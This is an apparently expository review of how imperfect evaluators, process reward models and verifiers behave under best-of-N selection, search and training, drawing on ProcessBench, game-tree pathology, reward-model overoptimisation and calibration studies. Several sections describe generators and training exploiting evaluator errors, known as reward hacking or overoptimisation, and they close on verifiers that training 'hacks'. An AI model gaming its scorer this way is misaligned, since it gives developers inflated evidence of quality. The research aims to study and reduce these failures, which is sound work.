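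Each set's score is the F1, the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. An evaluator that approves everything scores zero, because its accuracies are 0% and 100%.

Even among solutions with the correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, someone who checked only final answers would have passed more flawed solutions than sound ones.

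The later study, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), trained process reward models on step labels from different sources. For the Monte Carlo labels, the automatic kind described earlier, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight attempts from it reached the known answer. For a second set of labels, a large language model judged the steps of the same solutions directly. The study also used two public datasets, Math-Shepherd (Monte Carlo labels) and PRM800K (human labels).

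They then gave each evaluator two tests, best-of-8 and ProcessBench. In best-of-8, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. Each solution's score was the product of its step scores, and they judged the highest-scoring solution only by its final answer.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
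| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

A majority vote over the same eight answers scored 66.2%, and coverage was 74.7%.

The two tests rank the first three rows in opposite orders. Among these, the team's Monte Carlo labels produced the best selections and the worst error detection, while the human labels did the reverse with less than a third of the data. The Math-Shepherd evaluator doesn't fit this pattern because it came last on both tests.

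Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the generator often reaching the right answer through a wrong step. A Monte Carlo-trained evaluator tends to score such a solution highly, and best-of-8 counts this as a success. A stricter evaluator gives the solution a low score and may then choose one with a wrong answer, which lowers its best-of-8 accuracy even though it detected a real error.

To check whether evaluators approve such solutions, the team tested them on the 521 ProcessBench cases with a right answer and a wrong step. Seven public evaluators from other developers each averaged at most 28% at finding the wrong step. The evaluator trained on human labels averaged 38%, and the two models that the team eventually released averaged 54% and 58%. These averages weight the four problem sets equally, although GSM8K supplied only seven cases. One public evaluator, Skywork-PRM-7B, averaged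 27.8% overall because it got four of those seven right, but it averaged only 18% on the other three sets.

The team also looked at which step received the lowest score, since one low score pulls down the product for the whole solution. For four of the public evaluators, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these evaluators were largely judging answers, although developers had built them to judge reasoning. Zhang and colleagues blame this on developers tuning their evaluators to do well at best-of-N.

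That may be true, but Monte Carlo labels offer a simpler explanation for at least some of these evaluators. These labels teach an evaluator to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. When a solution is going wrong, it often becomes clear only at the end that this chance is low, so the lowest score would often fall on the final step even if nobody had tuned the evaluator for best-of-N.

### How much can the best-of-8 results show?

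The reversal is an average difference of 1.0 point between the evaluator trained on Monte Carlo labels and the one trained on human labels. Most of it comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, where they scored 41.9% and 37.1%, a gap of 13 out of 272 problems. On the other six benchmarks the average difference is about 0.4 points, and on OlympiadBench the evaluator trained on human labels did slightly better.

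Other choices moved the results by similar amounts. In an earlier trial, the team trained two evaluators on its own Monte Carlo data. The one trained on yes-or-no labels scored 65.5% at best-of-8, while the one trained on the fraction of successful attempts scored 64.4%, below the 64.9% of the evaluator trained on human labels. That evaluator rose to 65.6% when the lowest step score replaced the product of step scores. With differences this small, the study does not establish that the evaluators worse at finding errors are better at selecting answers.

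The table also shows that all four evaluators did worse than a majority vote, so a developer who included that baseline would not have been impressed by any of them. That makes it hard to call the Monte Carlo evaluator's best-of-8 score inflated, as Zhang and colleagues do.

The study gives better support to a more modest claim, that best-of-N can fail to separate a good judge of steps from a bad one. Two evaluators that the team trained from the same base model, one on Math-Shepherd and the other on human labels, make this clear:

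| Test | Math-Shepherd labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 28.9 | 56.5 |
| Best-of-8, 7-billion-parameter generator | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Best-of-8, 72-billion-parameter generator | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| Best-of-64, 7-billion-parameter generator (different benchmarks) | 54.9 | 55.2 |

One evaluator scores almost twice as high as the other at finding errors, yet three tests of selection show practically no difference between them.

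An evaluator can select well and still be poor at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an earlier reward model from the same team, scores complete answers. It reached 68.9% at best-of-8, well above the majority vote, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. The smaller of the team's two new process reward models scored slightly lower at best-of-8 (67.6%) but far higher on ProcessBench (73.5). The comparison is not quite fair, because the older model is ten times the size and its developers did not train it to score steps. Still, someone who wanted to find mistakes in students' work and chose between these two models by their best-of-8 results would have picked the wrong one.

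The two tests do agree when evaluators differ greatly in quality. Across the eleven process reward models in the team's main comparison, the published best-of-8 and ProcessBench scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Without the team's own two models, which lead on both tests, the correlation falls to about 0.3. As with RewardBench 2, much of the agreement comes from a few models whose scores are far from the rest.

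ProcessBench is also an imperfect test, because its results depend on where the evaluator's scores fall relative to a cut-off. On OlympiadBench, the evaluator trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels approved only 41.3% of error-free solutions, plausibly because a model often fails to finish a hard problem even from a valid step, so valid steps get low scores. This would hurt the evaluator on ProcessBench but hardly affect best-of-8 if all eight solutions to a hard problem received similarly low scores. Part of the gap between the two tests may therefore come from scores that are too low relative to the cut-off, which best-of-N doesn't use, and only part from the evaluator accepting wrong steps.

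The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results because they measure different things. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained an evaluator that estimates, at each step, the probability that the step breaks valid reasoning and the probability that it repairs an earlier error. In beam search it beat Qwen's released model by 5.6% on average. ProcessBench tests whether an evaluator can identify the first error, even if the solution later corrects it. Search requires an estimate of whether the solution is sound at the current step, so an evaluator that doesn't penalize a repaired mistake may be doing what search requires.

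## The case that more search exposes evaluator errors

On the third view, a good result with sixteen samples may only mean that the search was too small to find the candidates the evaluator overrates. The oldest evidence for this view comes from game-playing programs, which sometimes chose worse moves when they looked further ahead.

### Deeper search, worse moves

A traditional chess program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards by *minimax*, on the assumption that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. Until about 1980, nearly everyone believed that looking further ahead improved the decision. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) described games that show what researchers call *pathology*, meaning that looking further ahead makes the decision more random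 unless the search reaches the end of the game.

A two-level tree is enough to show the effect. Suppose you can play move A, which wins, or move B, which loses. The evaluator labels each position a win or a loss for you, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

If you look one move ahead, the evaluator labels A and B directly. It gets both right 81% of the time and gives them the same label 18% of the time, in which case you toss a coin. You therefore choose A 90% of the time.

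Now look two moves ahead, with two possible replies to each move. Since A wins, both replies to it leave you winning, but minimax rates A a win only if the evaluator labels both positions correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. B loses because at least one reply beats you. If exactly one does, minimax rates B a win when the evaluator mislabels that reply and gets the other right, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. So

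P(you choose A) = ½ + ½ × (0.81 − 0.09) = 86%

If both replies to B beat you, the 9% becomes 1% and you choose A exactly 90% of the time, as before. The extra level of search never helps here and sometimes hurts. More replies make the result worse, and with five replies to each move, only one of which beats B, you choose A 76% of the time.

The evaluator is as accurate on the deeper positions as on the shallow ones. But minimax treats every label as certain and acts on the most extreme one, so one good position mislabeled as bad is enough to make it reject a good move.

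Nau found the same effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. Two players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, one cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square remains and decides the winner. The obvious evaluator counts the ones left on the board. It becomes far more accurate near the end of the game, but in long games deeper search still tended to produce worse decisions.

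Nau then changed how the board is filled. Every move in the game tree gets a value of +1 or −1 at random, and the last square is a one if the values along the path to it add up to more than zero, so positions that share most of their path have similar strength. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared the two versions in simulations of 3,200 games each. The table gives the share of correct choices between a winning and a losing move, with seven moves left and five options at each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

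| Moves searched ahead | Independent squares | Related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

With only two options per move, the decline disappeared even for independent squares, where accuracy rose from 76.2% to 81.1% between depths 1 and 5. Nau also proved a theorem about games with many options per move. If the evaluator has some minimum chance of giving any position its top score, largely regardless of other positions' scores, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that all available moves receive that score and the program has to choose at random.

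### Why chess programs escaped

Chess programs had become strong by searching as deeply as possible, even when that meant using a cruder evaluator. Nau attributes this to neighbouring chess positions having similar strength. A bad move usually loses to many replies, so the program can misevaluate one of them and still rate the move as bad. In the two-level example, this accounts for the difference between 86% and 90%.

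A second possibility is that evaluation gets better deeper in the tree. Nau doubted this, because chess evaluators of the time were notoriously inaccurate in the endgame. Nau also reports Pearl's result that, in one class of games, the error has to fall by more than half with each extra level to avoid pathology. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek explains how evaluation could improve with depth even if the evaluator's scores are equally noisy everywhere. Each move changes the balance of a game by a limited amount, so positions close to an even one are also nearly even, while positions further down can be clearly won or lost. The evaluator will mistake a win for a loss less often when the win is clear. In Luštrek's model, this effect was enough to remove the pathology, even without any similarity between neighbouring positions.

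The third explanation is that some chess games end early in checkmate, so the program can use the known result. Pearl found that adding such endings at random throughout the tree also removed the pathology.

These explanations are compatible, and pathology does occur in some real games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that a 2010 study by Nau and others found it in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. It was worst where players had many options, neighbouring positions differed greatly and the evaluator used few distinct scores.

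Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that more search can lead to worse decisions even when the evaluator is perfect, so such a decline doesn't always mean the evaluator is faulty. Their proof covers a common form of Monte Carlo tree search in artificial games where every wrong move turns a win into a loss. It requires an exploration constant that grows faster than the search budget. This makes the program spread its visits almost evenly, and the average values of good and bad moves become hard to tell apart.

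Combining scores differently can also help. Nau treated them as independent probabilities of winning instead of taking the highest or lowest. This removed the pathology in the game with independent squares and gave clearly better decisions than minimax, although the method won only slightly more games in a tournament of 3,200.

### When more samples stop helping

Even without an opponent, best-of-N selects the highest of many imperfect scores. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, then trained a verifier to predict which ones reached the right answer. On test problems, accuracy rose as the 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and then began to fall.

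Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. This is a natural explanation, but the curve alone doesn't establish what was wrong with those solutions. They used 100 samples in most of their tests, which captured most of the benefit with modest computation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labeled which answer in each pair was better, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a small reward model and scored the selected answers with the large one, which they called the gold standard.

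As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell. They described it with the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

The gold score is zero for the generator's average answer, and d² is the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the system's answers from the generator's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

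The distance d grows very slowly with N, from about 1.4 at 16 samples to about 3.2 at 60,000. If the gold score peaked at N = 16, the gain would not disappear until N reached about 4,200. A developer could therefore use several times the best number of samples and still see better answers than the generator gives on its own, with no obvious sign that something was wrong.

Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

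Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then a higher score always means higher expected quality:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real, however large N becomes. Quality can fall only if the errors are of another kind. For example, the reward model might occasionally overrate an answer by a huge amount, or reward something like length that stops being useful in extreme cases. The third view therefore needs to be qualified, because more search makes noisy scores overstate the quality of the chosen answers, but makes the answers worse only if the highest scores tend to go to bad ones.

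The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard was also a learned model, so comparing the small reward models with it could not reveal faults they shared. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one, which may differ from how far the small model departs from human judgement.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The role of training data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao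 and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. The 2026 paper aims to work towards laws that predict how much performance is achievable.

### A ceiling that no budget removes

In programming and maths, developers often use rejection sampling with a test suite or an answer check as the verifier. Drawing more samples raises the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct.

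Take the earlier example of a generator that is right one time in five, but with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, the verifier accepts 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 71%

The budget affects only the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. One sample gives a correct accepted answer 20% of the time, five give 58%, ten give 69%, and twenty or more give 71%.

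In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets of tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. For an exercise on finding the positive numbers in a list, a model wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed the original tests, which used only integers, but failed the larger set.

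Weaker models had a higher share of false positives among their accepted programs. This limits how far extra sampling can make up for a weak generator. If GPT-4o's first attempt is right more often than a weaker model's accepted programs, the weaker model can't catch up, however many samples it draws. This was true of several models in the study. The figures come from 2024 models on short exercises, but the argument applies to any generator whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

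The ceiling differs from the decline that Gao and colleagues found, because more sampling on a single problem never lowers the chance of returning a correct answer. But it replaces "no answer" with a mixture of right and wrong answers, and across many problems the share of wrong answers in that mixture grows.

A model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B shows why. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply the following:

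| Attempt on which a program first passes | Share of all tasks | Wrong among those programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 42% |
| 3 | 7% | 58% |

The verifier is equally likely to accept a wrong program on every attempt. But easy tasks mostly pass right away, so nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and most programs that pass on a hard task are wrong.

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the figures above imply that it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. In experiments on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. When wrong programs did less harm, the best limit varied a good deal between models, because false positives increased much more slowly for some than for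 others. The researchers could not explain this difference.

### Harder problems, more false positives

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in mathematics, this time with people checking the solutions. They were studying how to choose solutions for training a model, and suspected that those found only after many attempts would often be flawed. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, write up to eight solutions to each problem, and an automatic verifier compared each final answer with the known one. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates checked 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from, and two language models checked larger samples.

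| Attempts needed | Judged wrong by mathematicians | Judged wrong by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Judged wrong by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

These percentages are the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, so they can rise even if the verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong solution. With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't.

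Some of the wrong solutions may still have had the right final answer. Rao and colleagues describe accepted solutions that reached the known answer through nonsensical reasoning, and their instructions to the language-model judges counted unsupported reasoning as a failure. Such a solution does little harm to someone who only needs the number, but more when it is used as training data or when someone relies on the argument. The language-model judges also found far fewer faults than the mathematicians, so a developer who used them to audit the verifier would have greatly underestimated the problem.

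### Small errors over many steps

An evaluator that steers an answer step by step has many chances to go wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, studied how such errors add up. In the simplest method, the system picks each next step with a probability proportional to

(generator's probability for the step) × (evaluator's value for the answer so far, including that step)

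This produces finished answers in the right proportions if the values are exactly correct, but small errors in the values can make the results badly wrong when the answer is long.

Their example uses strings of the letters a, b and c. The generator picks each letter at random, and a string is valid if it contains no c, so a and b should be equally common in valid strings. If the evaluator overrates every partial string ending in a by 10%, the system will choose a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters will have about 52 a's on average, which is well within normal variation. A string of 10,000 will have about 5,240, nearly five standard deviations above the expected 5,000, so hardly any string the system writes will look like a typical valid one.

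Every string is still valid, so the system would get a perfect score on an accuracy test. The fault appears only in the mix of answers, which matters if the developer wants varied test cases or a fair sample of possible solutions.

In another example, the evaluator gives the right value one step late. It can't help choose the current step, so the system does no better than the generator alone. But the late score shows whether the previous step was good, and a system that could backtrack could use it.

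Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, lets the system delete steps as well as add them. It gives each possible next step the same weight as before, and gives deletion of the last step a weight equal to the evaluator's value for the answer so far. If the values are correct, the system is equally likely to go forward or back. If the evaluator has overrated the current partial answer, the inflated score that made the system more likely to reach that answer also makes it more likely to go back. In the letter example, the system goes back about 51% of the time from a string ending in *a* and about 49% of the time from one ending in *b*.

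They proved that this removes the build-up of error if every step's value is within a fixed factor of the truth and finished answers can be checked exactly. VGB then produces answers in the right proportions, to any desired accuracy, whatever their length. An evaluator that gives a promising partial answer a value of zero breaks the first condition, and VGB will never explore that answer. If there is no exact final check and the errors are small only on average, VGB still gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing, but it does not reproduce the exact proportions.

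VGB takes more time. Its proven running time grows with the cube of the answer's length, though Rohatgi and colleagues say a simple change would reduce this to the square. Their experiments were also small. One used strings of 32 brackets, where VGB gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than the standard methods. In another, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB brought the lengths of the test cases closer to the right distribution (an error of 70 compared with 92), but made little difference on two other measures.

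The effect of extra search therefore depends on how the system uses it. In best-of-N, each extra sample is another chance for the evaluator to overrate a bad answer, but VGB can use extra steps to undo a choice that the evaluator got wrong. VGB's strongest guarantee also depends on an exact final check, similar to the test for checkmate in a chess program.

### Where the three views disagree

People who hold these three views can agree about how well a system works today but disagree about what will happen when someone changes it. For example, someone might use the score for another purpose, such as a threshold, a probability shown to users or a training signal. Those who judge evaluators by their selections would want a new test for that purpose. Those who distrust selections would expect hidden faults to matter there. On the third view, training is especially risky because it repeatedly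 pushes the generator towards high scores.

Larger sampling budgets test the third view most directly. Some researchers have used ROC curves and the upper tail of the score distribution to try to determine whether results with 16 samples can predict results with 1,000.

Reducing the amount of search is another way to tell the views apart. With less search, the system should do worse if search has been compensating for a poor evaluator, as averaging can in Monte Carlo tree search, and better if search has been finding candidates that the evaluator overrates.

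A new domain can change both the generator's success rate and the evaluator's errors. A lower success rate alone reduces the highest accuracy rejection sampling can reach, even with the same verifier. Harder problems may also affect beam search and repeated sampling differently, since beam search relies on the evaluator at every step.

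## Can an evaluator that ranks well be trusted in other uses?

After using an evaluator for best-of-N, a team may use the same scores to decide when to stop sampling, which answers to release without a human check, or how to train its next generator. An evaluator can work perfectly for best-of-N and still fail at all of these, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

### What best-of-N ignores

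Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score among N candidates. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores preserves their order, so best-of-N still returns the same answer. The function can even differ from one problem to the next. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses this property to express the results of best-of-N in terms of score quantiles alone.

The function must keep different scores different, and rounding can make them equal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 used only about twenty different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and about two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. Choosing by these scores achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection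 would have achieved. In a separate test on pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised this figure from 21% to 61%, so it could tell many of the tied answers apart.

The function also has to apply to the score of the whole answer. Suppose the two steps of solution A score 0.90 and 0.50, and both steps of solution B score 0.72. B has the higher average, 0.72 against 0.70. Squaring every step score keeps the steps in the same order but gives A the higher average, 0.53 against 0.52. If the system scores each answer by its lowest step instead of the average, B ranks higher with or without squaring.

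### A perfect ranking with misleading scores

Imagine an evaluator that gives every candidate

score = 0.9 + 0.1 × p

where p is the candidate's true chance of success. Best-of-N always picks the candidate with the best chance, so nobody could improve on its selections.

If the team adds a gate that releases any answer scoring at least 0.9, it will release every answer, because even a candidate with no chance of success scores 0.9. A rule that stops sampling at the first score of 0.95 can still stop at a candidate with only a 50% chance of success (p = 0.5), although a reader would take 0.95 to mean one failure in twenty.

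The damage can be worse if the system uses the score to set its budget. To have a probability C of drawing at least one correct answer, a system needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time and C is 99%, that is 90 samples. The evaluator's score for this problem is 0.905, and putting that into the formula in place of p gives 2 samples, which include a correct answer only about 10% of the time.

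The scores here are easy to correct because a team with some labeled answers could work out that p = 10 × (score − 0.9). Real evaluators are harder to correct because they overrate answers to some problems, and from some generators, more than others.

### Process reward models as forecasts

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores of process reward models match the generator's chance of success. They estimated that chance the way developers produce Monte Carlo labels. Each generator wrote eight solutions to every question, then tried eight times to finish each solution from every step. Eight tries give a noisy estimate, but the errors go in both directions, so they can't explain scores that are consistently too high.

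Their main evaluator was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of two models Zhang and colleagues released after their work on ProcessBench. It was among the best at both selecting answers and finding errors, but its scores were much too high. Across six generators, its expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH-500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on 60 problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Nearly all of the error on AIME was overestimation.

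This is partly because Qwen's developers trained the model to judge whether steps are correct, and a weak generator can write a correct first step and still have almost no chance of solving the problem. The evaluator also receives no information about which generator will continue the solution, and Park and colleagues point out that the chance of success depends on the generator.

Standard corrections such as temperature scaling fit one curve from old scores to new ones and apply it to every problem. They often failed on AIME, where the evaluator was much more overconfident than on the MATH problems used to fit the curve. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the evaluator to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For the 10% quantile, training penalizes predictions that are too high nine times as heavily as those that are too low. This produces a cautious forecast,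 which the true probability should exceed about nine times in ten.

After this correction, the calibration error was 0.09 to 0.15 on MATH-500 and below 0.10 on AIME. Some of the AIME improvement was easy to get because Llama-3.2-1B solves AIME problems only 0.4% of the time. Predicting a near-zero chance of success every time is therefore well calibrated, but it doesn't help choose between solutions.

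The correction made a large difference to adaptive budgets. Park and colleagues used the formula above with C = 99%, a maximum of 64 samples and the cautious 10% forecast. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of samples in brackets.

| Problems | Generator | One sample | Best-of-64 | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (40.8) |
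| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1.0) | 62.2% (23.2) |
| MATH-500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (1.0) | 85.7% (20.1) |
| AIME | Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% (1.2) | 18.9% (58.2) |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (61.7) |

When it used the original scores to set its sampling budget, the system drew about one sample per problem and lost the whole benefit of best-of-N. The evaluator's ranking did not cause this loss, because the same scores were used to pick the winner in every column that involved selection, and only the forecast that set the budget changed.

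With the original scores, the system also assigned all six generators the same budget. It sets the budget before it draws any samples, so the evaluator's only input is the question. This is a harsh test for a model built to find wrong steps, because an empty solution has no steps to check.

On AIME, the corrected forecasts used more than 90% of the full budget, so they saved little. Some of their scores were higher than best-of-64 and some were lower, but these differences are probably mostly chance, since one problem in 60 changes the score by 1.7 points.

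### Forecasting the whole range

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) tried to remove two weaknesses of quantile regression. The developer has to choose the quantiles before training, and the forecasts can contradict each other, for example when the 90% quantile is lower than the 80% one.

The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a chosen quantity. When the distributions are over single numbers and that quantity is the average squared distance moved, the best plan preserves order, so the lowest values go to the lowest places and the highest to the highest. The learned curve therefore never goes down as the quantile rises, and the system can read any quantile from it. The transport is *conditional* because the curve depends on the evaluator's internal representation of the question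 and the steps so far.

A sampling budget based on the whole distribution of possible success rates can be very different from one based on the average. Suppose a problem's success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average is 50%, and for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, the formula gives 7 samples. But if the rate is 10%, all 7 samples will be wrong almost half the time. Averaging the chance of at least one correct answer over both possible rates gives 38 samples.

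Ma and colleagues used optimal transport to cut the Brier score of Qwen's evaluator by an average of 44% on MATH problems and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. The MATH figures include problems used in training. Their version of quantile regression was simpler than Park's because it added a linear layer to the evaluator's stored internal states instead of fine-tuning the evaluator. The comparison therefore doesn't show that optimal transport is better than Park's method.

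The forecasts remained poor on hard problems. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the calibration error fell from 0.77 to 0.42, still far too high to read the scores as probabilities. With a different evaluator, ReasonEval-7B, the correction worsened the Brier score for one generator on MATH from 0.14 to 0.22. Ma and colleagues note that their method inherits the ranking quality of the evaluator it starts from.

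### Training uses the gaps between scores

Training a generator uses the scores in another way. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, the reward models that did best at selection barely improved the generator under PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that ranking accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training.

In one study, researchers trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the ground truth for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of a "true" and an imperfect model. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising against the imperfect model with the gain from optimising against the "true" one. The rank correlation between the imperfect model's accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of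 similar accuracy could still lead to generators of quite different quality.

On a test with five answers per prompt, calibration error barely predicted the final result, with a rank correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. Accuracy on the same test predicted it better, with a correlation of about 0.66 for both. These reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so the study covers a narrower range of faults than a developer would meet among models from different laboratories.

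Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why accuracy alone is not enough. In the simplest case, the generator has one adjustable weight for each possible answer. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original generator, training changes the weight of an answer in proportion to

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the average score of the generator's answers)

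Suppose the generator writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. If a reward model scores them 1 and 0, the change for the good answer is its probability times the amount its score exceeds the average, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the change is fifty times smaller, at 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the generator learns much more slowly from the second.

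*Reward variance* is the variance of the scores across the answers that the generator writes. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. If all the scores are squeezed together, like the scores between 0.9 and 1, a developer can spread them out by multiplying them. Multiplying helps less if the reward model uses most of its range on answers the generator rarely writes. For example, it might separate sensible answers from gibberish by a wide margin but separate two sensible answers by almost nothing.

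They also proved that training the simplified generator can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. It is enough for the inaccurate model to score one good answer much higher than all the others, because ranking the rest wrongly does little harm early in training.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated the scores of a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true scores. They trained five reward models to imitate ArmoRM and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but Pythia improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's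 own answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The experiment shows that a reward model can rank well and still be poor for training, but it included only six reward models, one of them built to make this point, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In the first two passes, training on one of the imitations did better than training on ArmoRM itself, but with longer training the true score levelled off sooner and could fall.

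Reward variance also depends on the generator, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one generator's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model differed between generators. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results when the reward model and the generator came from different lineages.

In best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

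### Errors that training exploits

Most studies of training against a faulty evaluator have to use another learned model as the ground truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues found a task where a program can compute the ground truth exactly (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026). In this task, an access policy allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can try them all and find every minimal set of features that determines a given decision.

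The generator has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. The exact score rewards it for naming relevant features and penalises it for adding irrelevant ones. Arunkumar and colleagues then built verifiers with one known defect each and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each one, computing the exact score during training.

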